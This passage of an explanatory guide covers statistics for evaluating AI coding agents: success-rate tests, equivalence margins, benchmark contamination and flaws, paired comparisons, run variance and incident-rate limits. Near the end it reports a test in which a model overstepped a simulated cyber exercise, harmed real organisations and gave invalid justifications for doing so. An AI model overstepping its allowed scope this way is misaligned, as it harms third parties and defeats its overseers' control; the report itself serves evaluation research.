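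This test is one-sided because the team only wants to know whether the claim is too high. A two-sided test, with a 2.5% risk of a false rejection in each direction, would reject at nine or fewer successes, or at 19 or more. The team has to choose between the tests before seeing the results, because picking the one-sided test after seeing ten successes raises the risk of a false rejection above the stated 5%.

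The power of the one-sided test depends on the agent's true success rate:

| True success rate | Chance of rejecting the 70% claim |
|---|---|
| 60% | 24% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 43% | 81% |
| 35% | 95% |

The trial will almost certainly detect the shortfall if the agent's true rate is half the advertised one, but it will miss a gap of 20 percentage points about two times in five if the true rate is 50%.

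The next table gives the one-sided cut-off for other claims, and the gap that a 20-task trial has about an 80% chance of detecting.

| Claimed rate | Reject at or below | Risk of false rejection | True rate detected 80% of the time | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15 successes | 4.3% | 69% | 21 |
| 70% | 10 successes | 4.8% | 43% | 27 |
| 50% | 5 successes | 2.1% | 20% | 30 |
| 30% | 2 successes | 3.5% | 8% | 22 |
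| 13.86% | No possible result | – | – | – |

A trial of 20 tasks can therefore reliably detect only gaps of about 20 to 30 points. The detectable gap is largest for claims near 50%, partly because the number of successes varies most by chance there. The cut-off must also be a whole number. Against a claim of 50%, a cut-off of six successes would carry a 5.8% risk of false rejection, so the team must use five, which lowers the risk to 2.1% but reduces power.

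These calculations treat the claimed rate as exact, although a benchmark score has its own random error. This error hardly matters for a large benchmark. A score of 70% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about two percentage points, compared with about ten for a 20-task trial.

### Why a claim needs more than survival

If the agent completes 14 of the 20 tasks, its observed rate equals the claimed 70%. But the exact 95% interval runs from 46% to 88%, so the result is also compatible with much lower rates, such as 50%.

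A small trial can easily fail to reject a false claim. With five tasks, the team could reject the 70% claim only if the agent succeeded on at most one. If the agent's true success rate were 50%, the team would fail to reject the claim 81% of the time, compared with 41% for 20 tasks. If failing to reject the claim counted as support for it, a vendor with a poor product would benefit from running the smallest trial it could.

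Medical researchers have often made this mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 studies from the 1990s that investigated whether two treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. In 67% of them, the researchers claimed equivalence after an ordinary test found no significant difference. Only 23% used a suitable test with a boundary set in advance.

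Data can rule out every success rate outside a chosen range, but they can't prove that the rate is exactly 70%. As *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* explains, that would take an estimate with no bias and infinite precision. An equivalence margin, the largest difference from the claimed rate that would be too small to matter, sets the range. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials*, which discusses drug trials, stresses that the margin is a judgement about what is important, and that researchers should specify and justify it beforehand. If the billing team would make the same decision at any success rate between 60% and 80%, its margin around 70% is ten percentage points.

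The usual method is two one-sided tests, one to reject rates of 60% or less and the other to reject rates of 80% or more. The claim is supported only if both tests reject. *Combining difference and equivalence test results in spatial maps* gives the equivalent rule that the whole 90% confidence interval must lie inside the margin. The level is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error in one direction.

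For 14 successes in 20 tasks, the exact 90% interval is 49% to 86%, which is 37 points wide, but the margin allows only 20. No result from fewer than 60 tasks could pass this test. To pass with 100 tasks, the agent would need between 69 and 72 successes, and an agent with a true rate of exactly 70% would score in that range only 34% of the time.

For an 80% chance of passing, the normal approximation gives the number of tasks as:

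*n* ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / Δ² = 8.57 × 0.21 / 0.01 ≈ 180

Here *p* is the true rate, which the formula assumes equals the claimed rate, and Δ is the margin. The 1.645 limits each test's false-positive rate to 5%, and the 1.282 gives each test a 10% chance of failing to reject when the two rates are equal. The exact binomial calculation gives a slightly higher number, just under 200. A margin of five points would require about four times as many tasks.

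A team that doesn't mind a success rate above the claimed one can use a non-inferiority test, which only has to rule out rates that are too low. To rule out rates of 60% or less, the agent needs 17 successes in 20 tasks. An agent with a true rate of 70% has only an 11% chance of reaching that number. If the team would accept any rate above 50%, 15 successes are enough, and the same agent has a 42% chance of reaching them.

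### Reasons for a gap between the two rates

A clear rejection shows that the agent's rate in the trial was lower than its benchmark score, but this could have several causes and doesn't show that the vendor misreported the score. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-deployment tests to reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. It cites an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, with errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, but their benchmark scores were similar to those of the more reliable models. The report also notes that some experts recommend field tests as a complement to model evaluations.

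*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, and finds that systems with strong benchmark results often were not reliably useful. Those cases show that large gaps between benchmark results and usefulness occur, but documented cases aren't a random sample, so they can't show how common such gaps are.

For a coding agent, the main reasons for a gap are:

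| Reason | Usual effect | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Either direction | Exact test or confidence interval |
| Kind of task and wording | Often lowers the field rate | Give the agent the same tasks with fuller descriptions |
| Grader | Maintainers tend to be stricter than tests | Grade the same submissions both ways |
| Agent version and set-up | Either direction | Run the trial's version on the benchmark |
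| Human help | Raises the field rate | Record the result before and after help |
| Flawed benchmark tasks | Lower the score if tests are too strict, raise it if they are too weak | Audit the tasks |
| Leaked solutions | Raise the benchmark score | Use new or private tasks |

#### Tasks and wording

Benchmarks cover a small part of the work people do. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to match tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to US occupations. Most of the tasks were in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment. Management, where 88% of the work is digital, accounted for only 1.4% of the tasks. This imbalance matters little to a team fixing bugs, but a law firm that relies on a coding score is using evidence from a different kind of work.

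Even when the job is the same, real requests describe it differently from benchmark tasks. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 real requests to coding agents with 1,229 problem descriptions from two versions of SWE-bench. In 88% of the real requests, users stated only the problem, or added a little context such as a link. The benchmark descriptions often included steps to reproduce a bug or details of the computing environment, and only 7% gave as little information as those requests.

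Kim and colleagues then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to resemble the real requests, keeping the underlying task and reference solution the same. They ran seven models three times on each version. Every model did worse on the realistic requests, by 6.4 percentage points on average. Scores fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 points on requests for new features.

To find the cause, the researchers removed one kind of information at a time from the bug reports given to four of the models. Without a description of what the software should do, the share of bugs the models fixed fell by eight percentage points. Removing the reproduction steps and environment details made no consistent difference, and neither did a casual style when the content stayed the same. The billing team can apply this by stating the correct behaviour in every bug report it gives the agent. The tests did not include the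 strongest models of the time, which may be better at guessing what users want. The agents also couldn't ask questions, though they often can in ordinary use.

#### Graders, versions and help

The choice of grader can produce a much larger gap. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a 24-point difference between tests and maintainers. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 70% of the billing team's bugs, but maintainers would accept only 46% of its fixes. A 20-task trial graded by maintainers would then have a 72% chance of rejecting the 70% claim, even though the claim is correct by the benchmark's standard.

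The agent may also differ from the one that earned the score, because its model or scaffold can change. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that a major upgrade of its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026 significantly improved the models' scores. Testers may also leave out different tasks. Epoch AI excludes 16 of the 500 because they don't run reliably on its systems, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. Such exclusions probably have little effect, since leaving out Epoch AI's 16 would change GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard by only 0.1 points.

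Help can also make a field rate higher than the benchmark score. When Cognition gave Devin the final unit tests along with the problem description, its success rate rose to 23% on a sample of 100 issues (95% Wilson interval 16% to 32%). Developers often write a test before the code that has to pass it, so this is a realistic way to use an agent. But the 23% is not comparable with the 13.86% score, because Devin could see the tests used to grade it.

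#### Flaws and leaks in the benchmark

The benchmark can be wrong too. Cognition found one SWE-bench issue where the tests required an exact error message that the description didn't give, so an agent could pass only by guessing or remembering the wording. OpenAI later had engineers review 1,699 of the original issues for such problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

Faults remained even after this review. Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. OpenAI's 2026 audit found serious faults in tasks that make up 16% of the whole benchmark. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) points out that this is a minimum, because the audit covered only part of the benchmark. In about 35% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the code that a correct solution didn't need. In another 19%, they checked for functions that the description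 didn't mention.

Such flaws make a score too low. If 16% of the tasks were impossible and an agent solved 70% of the full set, it would have solved about 83% of the valid ones. But a score can also be too high, because SWE-bench's tasks and solutions are public and may be in a model's training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from Django's release notes during training.

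OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the benchmark. All three reproduced parts of some solutions or task descriptions, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how many points it added to their scores.

The same two problems affect SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of those tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, sound tasks can account for at most about 70 points of the top score, so at least about ten points must come from broken ones. Weak tests or copying may explain those points. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the rating company Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions from the projects'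 histories.

### Changing one thing at a time

A team can separate some of these causes by changing one thing at a time. The grader is the easiest to isolate because changing it doesn't require new runs. The billing team could draw 20 fixed bugs for which its developers wrote tests, and hide the tests and fixes from the agent. The team would grade each submission as SWE-bench does, by checking that the hidden tests pass and that nothing else has broken. Maintainers would judge the same submissions without knowing the test results.

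Suppose the agent scores 80% on the benchmark, so the team expects 16 successes in 20 tasks. The agent passes the tests on 14 tasks, but maintainers accept only nine of its fixes, all from those 14 tasks.

| Grader | Successes | Chance of so few if the true rate is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| The developers' tests | 14 of 20 | 20% |
| Maintainers | 9 of 20 | 0.06% |

The trial firmly rejects a success rate of 80% under the maintainers' standard but not under the benchmark's, where the shortfall of two tasks could easily be chance. A team that had asked only its maintainers might have blamed the vendor for an inflated score, when the maintainers' stricter standard accounted for five of the seven missing successes. The 14 passes under the benchmark's standard still don't confirm the 80%, since their exact 95% interval goes down to 46%.

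The effect of human help is almost as easy to isolate. The team saves the agent's work before anyone answers a question or comments on it, then grades both that version and the final one. To measure the effect of wording, the team has to run each task again with a fuller description, so some of the difference will be ordinary variation between runs. Running each version several times reduces the effect of that variation. To check the agent's version and set-up, the team can run the exact configuration from the trial on a few hundred benchmark tasks, which takes little human time because the grading is automated.

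Separating the effect of leaked solutions from the effect of different tasks is much harder. A company's private bugs can't have been in the public training data, but they involve different code and tools, and perhaps a different programming language. If the agent does worse on them, the team can't tell how much of the drop comes from not having seen the solutions in training and how much from unfamiliar work. Public issues from the benchmark's own projects, dated after the model's training ended, would make a closer comparison.

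Twenty tasks are also too few to measure the smaller effects. The average drop that Kim and colleagues found for realistic wording is about one task in 20, and they needed 381 tasks, with three runs per model on each version, to measure it.

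## Comparing two agents on the same tasks

The billing team may care more about whether a new agent beats its current one than about the new agent's exact success rate. Comparing this month's count for the new agent with last month's for the old one is risky, because this month's bugs may be easier. Giving both agents the same bugs removes that problem. People can't do a task twice without remembering it, so in METR's randomised trials developers did each task only once, either with AI or without it. But an agent can start afresh if the team restores the old code and clears any notes the agent has saved.

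### What pairing removes

Suppose agents A and B both try the same 20 bugs.

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| A fails | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

A leads by 14 to 9, or 25 percentage points. The random error in that lead depends on the variance of the difference between the agents' results on a task:

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 × Cov(*A*, *B*)

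*A* and *B* are each 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The covariance, Cov(*A*, *B*), measures how much the two agents tend to succeed on the same tasks. It is zero if they work on separate tasks. On shared tasks it is usually positive, because a hard bug is hard for both agents, and subtracting the covariance removes this shared variation in difficulty. Here, the lead has a standard error of 12 points, compared with 15 if each agent had a separate set of 20 bugs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) calculates that, for 40 pairs of language models on a public leaderboard, a paired test typically needs less than half as many questions as an unpaired one.

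Only seven of the 20 bugs help show which agent is better, because both agents fixed eight of the others and both failed on the remaining five. Those 13 bugs still affect the size of the lead, since a split of 6 to 1 is a lead of 25 percentage points in a trial of 20 tasks but only 2.5 in a trial of 200. Trials commonly waste effort on tasks that are far too hard. In *GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 110 programming tasks from video games, all 11 agents failed on 43 tasks, so those tasks couldn't help to separate any two agents.

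### The exact McNemar test

McNemar's test uses only the tasks on which the agents differ. In its exact form it is the same as the sign test, and it takes three steps:

1. Count the tasks that only A solved (*a*) and the tasks that only B solved (*b*).
2. Assume that the agents are equally good. Each differing task is then equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a fair coin.
3. Calculate how often *a* + *b* tosses would split at least as unevenly as the agents did, in either direction.

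With *m* as the smaller of the two counts, the two-sided P value is:

P = 2 × Σ C(*a* + *b*, *i*) × 0.5ᵃ⁺ᵇ, summed from *i* = 0 to *m*

If the counts are equal, the formula gives more than 1 and the P value is 1.

Seven tosses can fall in 128 equally likely ways. In one of them B wins no tosses, and in seven of them B wins exactly one, so the chance of a split at least this good for A is 8/128, or 6.25%. Doubling it to allow for an equally good result for B gives a P value of 0.125. A's 25-point lead is therefore not significant at the 5% level, and it wouldn't be even if the team had chosen a one-sided test in advance, which would give a P value of 0.0625. An approximate 95% interval for the lead, calculated after adding half a task to each of the four cells of the table, runs from −1 to 46 points.

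Many statistics packages use a chi-square approximation instead, which is unreliable when the agents differ on few tasks. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) sets the minimum at about 25 differing tasks, which a 20-task trial cannot reach. If A won all five differing tasks, the approximation without a continuity correction would give a P value of 0.025, but the exact value is 0.0625.

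If the two agents' results differ on only five tasks, a two-sided test cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level. With six such tasks, it can do so only if the same agent wins all six (p = 2 × 0.5⁶ = 0.031).

| Differing tasks | Closest split that is significant | Two-sided P value | Lead in a 20-task trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | – | – |
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 0.031 | 30 points |
| 7 | 7 to 0 | 0.016 | 35 points |
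| 8 | 8 to 0 | 0.008 | 40 points |
| 9 | 8 to 1 | 0.039 | 35 points |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 0.021 | 40 points |
| 12 | 10 to 2 | 0.039 | 40 points |

In a 20-task trial, agent A must lead agent B by at least 30 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant, and a 30-point lead is enough only if B never succeeds where A fails. Suppose that, on average, A alone solves 30% of tasks and B alone solves 5%, so A's true lead is 25 points. Such a trial would then give a significant result only 32% of the time.

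For an 80% chance of a significant result, the normal approximation that Kotawala uses gives the number of tasks as:

*N* ≈ 7.85 × (*d* − δ²) / δ²

Here *d* is the share of tasks on which the agents differ and δ is the true lead. Detecting the 25-point lead above takes about 36 tasks, and somewhat more with the exact test. If the agents differ on a quarter of tasks and one is five points better, detecting that lead takes almost 780 tasks.

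Comparing many agents makes false positives more likely. In *GameEngineBench*, Claude Fable 5 solved 46.4% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 34.5%. Of the tasks that only one of the two solved, Fable solved 21 and GPT-5.5 solved eight, which gives a P value of 0.024. But the 11 agents form 55 pairs, and even if all the agents were equally good, two or three pairs could have differed significantly at the 5% level by chance. After correcting for this, La and colleagues got a P value of 0.48 and treated the two as tied. A team needs this correction if it tries five agents and then tests the best against the worst, but not if it chose which two to compare before the trial.

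The two counts are also worth publishing, and *NeutronGym* (2026) publishes them for its comparisons. Readers can see from "six to one" how few tasks the result depends on, which they can't work out from "14 against 9".

### How much one agent varies between runs

Some of the seven bugs on which the agents differed might have turned out the other way if the agents had been run again. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this kind of variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds and two temperatures. (Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is.) They ran each of the 12 set-ups ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 runs in total.

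In each set-up, the best and worst of the ten scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart, and the typical standard deviation was 1.5 points. Setting the temperature to zero should in theory make a model produce the same output every time, but the scores still varied because of details such as rounding and the way servers batch requests. Two runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one example, two runs on a bug in the Django web framework matched for 93 tokens. Then one searched the whole directory for the faulty code and fixed the bug, while the other looked in a particular file and did not fix it.

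This luck matters more in a small trial. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to 7.5 points on 20 similar tasks, or one and a half tasks. Two runs of the same agent would then differ on four or five of the 20 tasks.

Other agents' results vary less between runs. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 11.5% of 980 web-development tasks, or about two in 20, changed between pass and fail when the same model tried them again. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), an agent using the Astra model at low effort tried 50 computer-use tasks five times each. It fully solved 42 every time, never fully solved six, and had mixed results on only two.

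McNemar's test already allows for luck in individual runs, because a lucky run is as likely to favour one of two equal agents as the other. But lucky wins on both sides reduce the test's power to detect a real difference.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs it takes to distinguish a real improvement from luck. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement takes nine runs per agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36. Each run covers the whole 500-task benchmark, so 36 runs means 18,000 attempts per agent. The calculation treats the tasks as fixed, so the runs would show whether one agent is better on those 500, and the answer might differ for another 500. The exact figures may not apply to today's best agents, because the models were all open-weight and most of the set-ups solved under 40% of the tasks.

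### Another run or another task

An agent's success rate in a trial varies for two reasons: some tasks are harder than others, and runs of the same task can have different results. If the team runs each of *n* tasks *k* times, the variance of the mean success rate is:

Var = σ_b² / *n* + σ_w² / (*n* × *k*)

Let *p*ᵢ be the agent's chance of success on task *i*. The between-task variance, σ_b², is the variance of these chances across tasks. The within-task variance, σ_w², is the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). Running each task more times reduces only the within-task contribution to the error in the agent's average score, while adding tasks reduces both contributions.

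The intraclass correlation (ICC) is σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²). Earlier, the ICC measured how alike tasks from one repository are, but here the cluster is a single task and its members are the runs. The table gives the standard error for an agent with a 50% success rate.

| Tasks × runs of each | Total runs | Standard error, ICC 0.7 | Standard error, ICC 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 1 | 20 | 11.2 points | 11.2 points |
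| 20 × 2 | 40 | 10.3 points | 9.0 points |
| 40 × 1 | 40 | 7.9 points | 7.9 points |
| 20 × 5 | 100 | 9.7 points | 7.4 points |
| 100 × 1 | 100 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 20 × unlimited | – | 9.4 points | 6.1 points |

For a fixed number of runs, using each run on a new task always gives a result at least as precise as repeating tasks. At an ICC of 0.7, running 40 tasks once each gives a more precise result than running 20 tasks, no matter how many times those 20 are repeated.

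The ICCs of real agents vary widely. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) mostly used 64 runs per question on the GAIA benchmark, whose questions often need web searches and other tools, and on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents. On GAIA, the ICC ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, which it answered correctly 6.6% of the time, to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. ICC estimates settled after 8 to 16 runs on the easier GAIA questions and about 32 on the hardest.

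Mustahsan and colleagues recommend publishing the ICC alongside accuracy, which would help others plan trials. An accuracy gain doesn't need a higher ICC to be trustworthy, although they argue that it does. An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs at every task has an ICC of zero, because no task is harder for it than another. Most teams would prefer it to an agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, which has an ICC of one. In the paper's own FRAMES results, GPT-5 scored 14 points higher in accuracy than GPT-4o with search but had a lower ICC.

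The paper also includes a standard error formula that treats every run as independent. For GPT-4o on the easiest GAIA questions, that formula would give a margin of ±1.4 points. The published margin is ±8.7, which is about right for 53 questions.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this mistake on 99 coding problems with five runs each. Intervals that pooled all the runs were about half as wide as they should have been for predicting results on new problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the correct interval by only 14% for the typical model, because models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. The models gave single answers to short problems, though, and agents on long tasks may be less consistent.

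Repetition is more attractive when tasks are expensive to prepare. Zhou and colleagues give the best number of runs per task as:

*k* = √((σ_w² / σ_b²) × (*c*_task / *c*_run))

*c*_task is the time or money needed to prepare a task, and *c*_run is the time or money needed for each run, including grading. Suppose the billing team needs an hour to set up an old bug and a maintainer needs 15 minutes to grade each fix. With an ICC of 0.7, the formula gives 1.3, so one run per bug is about right. If automated tests grade the fixes and *c*_run is a twentieth of *c*_task, the formula gives 2.9 for the same ICC, or about three runs.

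### Repeated runs in a paired comparison

Extra runs do more good when the team is comparing two similar agents. Pairing cancels most of the between-task variance, because both agents find the same tasks hard, but it can't cancel the luck of separate runs. Most of the remaining error may then come from that luck. The variance of the lead is:

Var = [Var(*p*_A − *p*_B) + (σ²_w,A + σ²_w,B) / *k*] / *n*

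Suppose two agents each have a 50% success rate and an ICC of 0.5, and the difference between their chances of success on the same task, *p*_A − *p*_B, has a variance of 0.03 across tasks. If each agent runs 20 tasks once, the standard error of one agent's lead over the other is 11.8 percentage points. Running each task five times reduces it to 6.3 points. Using the same number of runs on 100 different tasks reduces it slightly more, to 5.3 points.

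*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that random variation between runs was usually the larger source of error when comparing two language models on the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest detectable gap between typical models was about 11 points in an unpaired comparison, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and many runs per problem. On another benchmark, differences between questions mattered more at a low temperature, so repeated runs would have helped less.

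A team that runs each task several times must still treat the task as the unit of analysis. *Lost in the Request* (2026) does this to test whether rewording a request changes how well an email agent handles it. For each task, it averages the runs with each wording and takes the difference from the original wording. It then tests those differences across tasks with the bootstrap, which is too unreliable for 20 tasks. A team comparing two agents on so few tasks can instead use the sign test, recording which agent succeeded on more of its runs of each task and dropping ties. If each agent attempts each of 20 tasks three times, its 60 runs therefore contribute to at most 20 results.

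The extreme case is one task with many runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had three coding agents, each with two models, improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of the six combinations 52 times. Individual runs of one combination varied more than the averages of the six combinations did. In the comparisons they report, a team comparing two agents with the same model, or two models with the same agent, on three runs of each would have picked the worse one between 28% and 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Even that many runs would have shown only which agent is better at this one task.

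### How many tasks reproduce a benchmark's verdict

Teams that run only part of a benchmark to save money need to know how often the partial result agrees with the full one. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, July 2026) tested this by replaying published results. The study took pairs of agents that had already completed a benchmark, revealed their results in hundreds of different task orders, and checked after every 5% of the tasks whether the partial results supported the full result on which agent scored higher.

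In the partial result, A was classed as ahead or not ahead only if at least 95% of bootstrap resamples agreed and the revealed tasks included each group, such as each repository, roughly in proportion to its share of the benchmark. Otherwise, the comparison was left unresolved.

A share of the tasks counted as large enough if wrong verdicts stayed at or below 5% in each direction and no more than 25% of comparisons were unresolved. Without the limit on unresolved comparisons, a rule could look very accurate by deciding only the easy cases.

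| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks | Share needed | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Operating everyday apps through code | 585 | 15% | 88 |
| tau-bench | Customer service | 278 | 25% | 70 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing GitHub issues | 496 | 90% | 447 |
| SWE-bench Lite | Fixing GitHub issues | 300 | Not enough at 95% | More than 285 |

The SWE-bench totals are the typical number of tasks that both agents in a pair completed. Even in the easiest case, the partial run needed 70 tasks and could leave a quarter of comparisons undecided. On tau-bench, 28 tasks (10%) were not enough. Replacing the bootstrap with the exact McNemar test raised the requirement to 147 tasks for AppWorld, 98 for tau-bench and 472 for SWE-bench Verified.

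The SWE-bench figures were high because too many comparisons were unresolved, not because too many verdicts were wrong. With a quarter of SWE-bench Verified revealed, the error rate was already within its limit, but 94% of comparisons were unresolved. Close scores can't explain most of these, since one agent led by more than ten points in 54 of the 78 pairs. The rule about covering every repository is a more likely cause. On SWE-bench Lite, 75% of the tasks were enough when that rule was loosened by one task per repository. Under the original rule, 35% of the Lite tasks, or 105, were enough when the question was only whether one agent was more than ten points better. The 90% figure for SWE-bench Verified is therefore a poor guide for a team with a single code base.

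The order of the tasks also matters. Running the cheapest quarter of tau-bench first used 11.5% of the money, but it failed to detect the lead in four of the five cases where one agent was more than five points better.

The replays treat the full benchmark's result as correct, although that result also has random error. Huang makes no claim about future tasks, and the tau-bench figure comes from only four agents. A billing team choosing an agent for next year's bugs faces more uncertainty than someone predicting the final result of a partly finished benchmark.

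The team can still use the third verdict and call the comparison unresolved, because a split of 6 to 1 does not meet a 5% rule. This is different from finding that the agents are equally good. If switching is expensive, the team has reason to keep its present agent for now. If the two cost the same and switching is easy, A is still the better bet.

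## What a trial without incidents says about safety

A count of successes leaves out damage. Suppose the billing team's agent gets through its 20 tasks without once deleting data, exposing a password or sending a customer a wrong bill. Those 20 clean runs only give an upper limit on the incident rate, which isn't enough to show that the agent is safe. The limit is the highest rate still compatible with seeing no incidents, in this case 13.9%, or about one run in seven.

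### The limit after zero incidents

Let *p* be the chance that a run causes an incident, meaning damage of a kind the team defined before the trial. If the runs are independent, *n* of them in a row stay clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% limit is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 0 incidents in 20 runs, the 95% upper limit on the agent's incident rate is 13.9%. An agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of finishing the trial without an incident. The limit is one-sided because the team only wants to know how high the rate might be. The two-sided exact 95% interval ends at 16.8%.

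Taking logarithms gives an approximation that is easy to work out mentally. When *p* is small, *n* × ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*np*, and ln 0.05 is about −2.996, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Clean runs | Exact upper limit | Rule of three | Weekly incidents at that limit, with 200 runs a week |
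|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 28 |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% | 10 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2 |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.2 |

The 28 incidents a week are an upper limit rather than a forecast, and the true number may well be zero. But a company that plans 200 runs a week can't rule out 28 from this trial alone. To rule out more than one incident a year, it would need about 31,000 runs without an incident, which would take three years at that volume. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate of more than one incident per period always takes about three such periods without one.

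The same formula gives the chance that a trial misses a problem altogether:

| True incident rate | No incident in 20 runs | In 100 runs | In 300 runs | In 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 74% | 5% |

An agent that does harm in 1% of its runs has an 82% chance of doing none in a 20-run trial. Large public test sets have the same problem with rarer harms. The biggest of the eight safety test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, and a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would have a 12% chance of completing them all without a harmful result.

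Whether a limit is low enough depends on how much harm the team could accept. Few companies would tolerate a 20% chance of losing customer data, but *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) set 20% beforehand as a tolerable rate of false alarms for a fault detector. The detector raised no false alarms on 20 healthy components of a simulated system, which gave a limit of 13.9%. Because this was below 20%, the researchers could call the detector good enough for their purpose, though not free of false alarms.

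### One incident in 20 runs

Suppose the agent deletes a live database table in one of its 20 runs. The exact two-sided 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.1% to 24.9%, so the team knows little more about the rate than before, but it now knows that the agent can delete a live table. At 200 runs a week, the lower end of the interval would mean a deleted table about every four weeks, and the upper end would mean 50 a week. If even one a month is unacceptable, the team can stop the trial without estimating the rate more precisely.

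The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was in a similar position in 2026 after it gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, with internet access switched on and the developer's usual safeguards switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs (95% Wilson interval 11% to 35%) and affected real people and organisations. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, which would have been necessary whether the true rate was 11% or 35%. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) recounts that the institute resumed most of its testing only after it had tightened internet access and begun to monitor runs live.

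The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises against discounting the incident for that reason. When the researchers recreated the situation in simulation, the model gave invalid justifications for this belief. It also frequently went ahead in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

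A clean trial can, however, be stronger evidence about the *rate* than a single incident. Kaur compares how much each result should shift belief between a higher harm rate and one half as large. For a common harm, with possible rates of 10% and 5%, a 20-run trial is about three times as likely to have no incidents at the lower rate, so a clean trial is useful evidence for that rate. A single incident is 1.4 times as likely at 5% as at 10%, so it also favours the lower rate, but only weakly. For a rare harm, with possible rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean trial of the same size provides almost no evidence, favouring the lower rate by a factor of only 1.1, while one incident favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.8.

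### How the formula's assumptions fail

The limit of 13.9% holds if the runs are independent, conditions stay the same after the trial, and somebody notices every incident. Any of these assumptions can be wrong without the incident count showing it.

Suppose an agent destroys data only in repositories with an unusual backup script, and one in ten of a company's repositories has one. If the team draws 20 repositories at random and runs one task in each, the chance of seeing no incident is 12%. If it runs all 20 tasks in one randomly chosen repository, the chance is 90%. For this kind of harm, *n* is the number of repositories, not tasks, and a trial without incidents in five repositories cannot rule out rates up to 45%. Zhu and Chang correctly based their safety limit on 20 components rather than on the roughly 3.5 million simulated episodes in their experiment.

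In adaptive testing, an expert repeatedly tries to provoke an agent into misbehaving, adjusting each attempt based on the last. Kaur counts an afternoon of this as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts. An independent repetition would start afresh, for example with a different expert.

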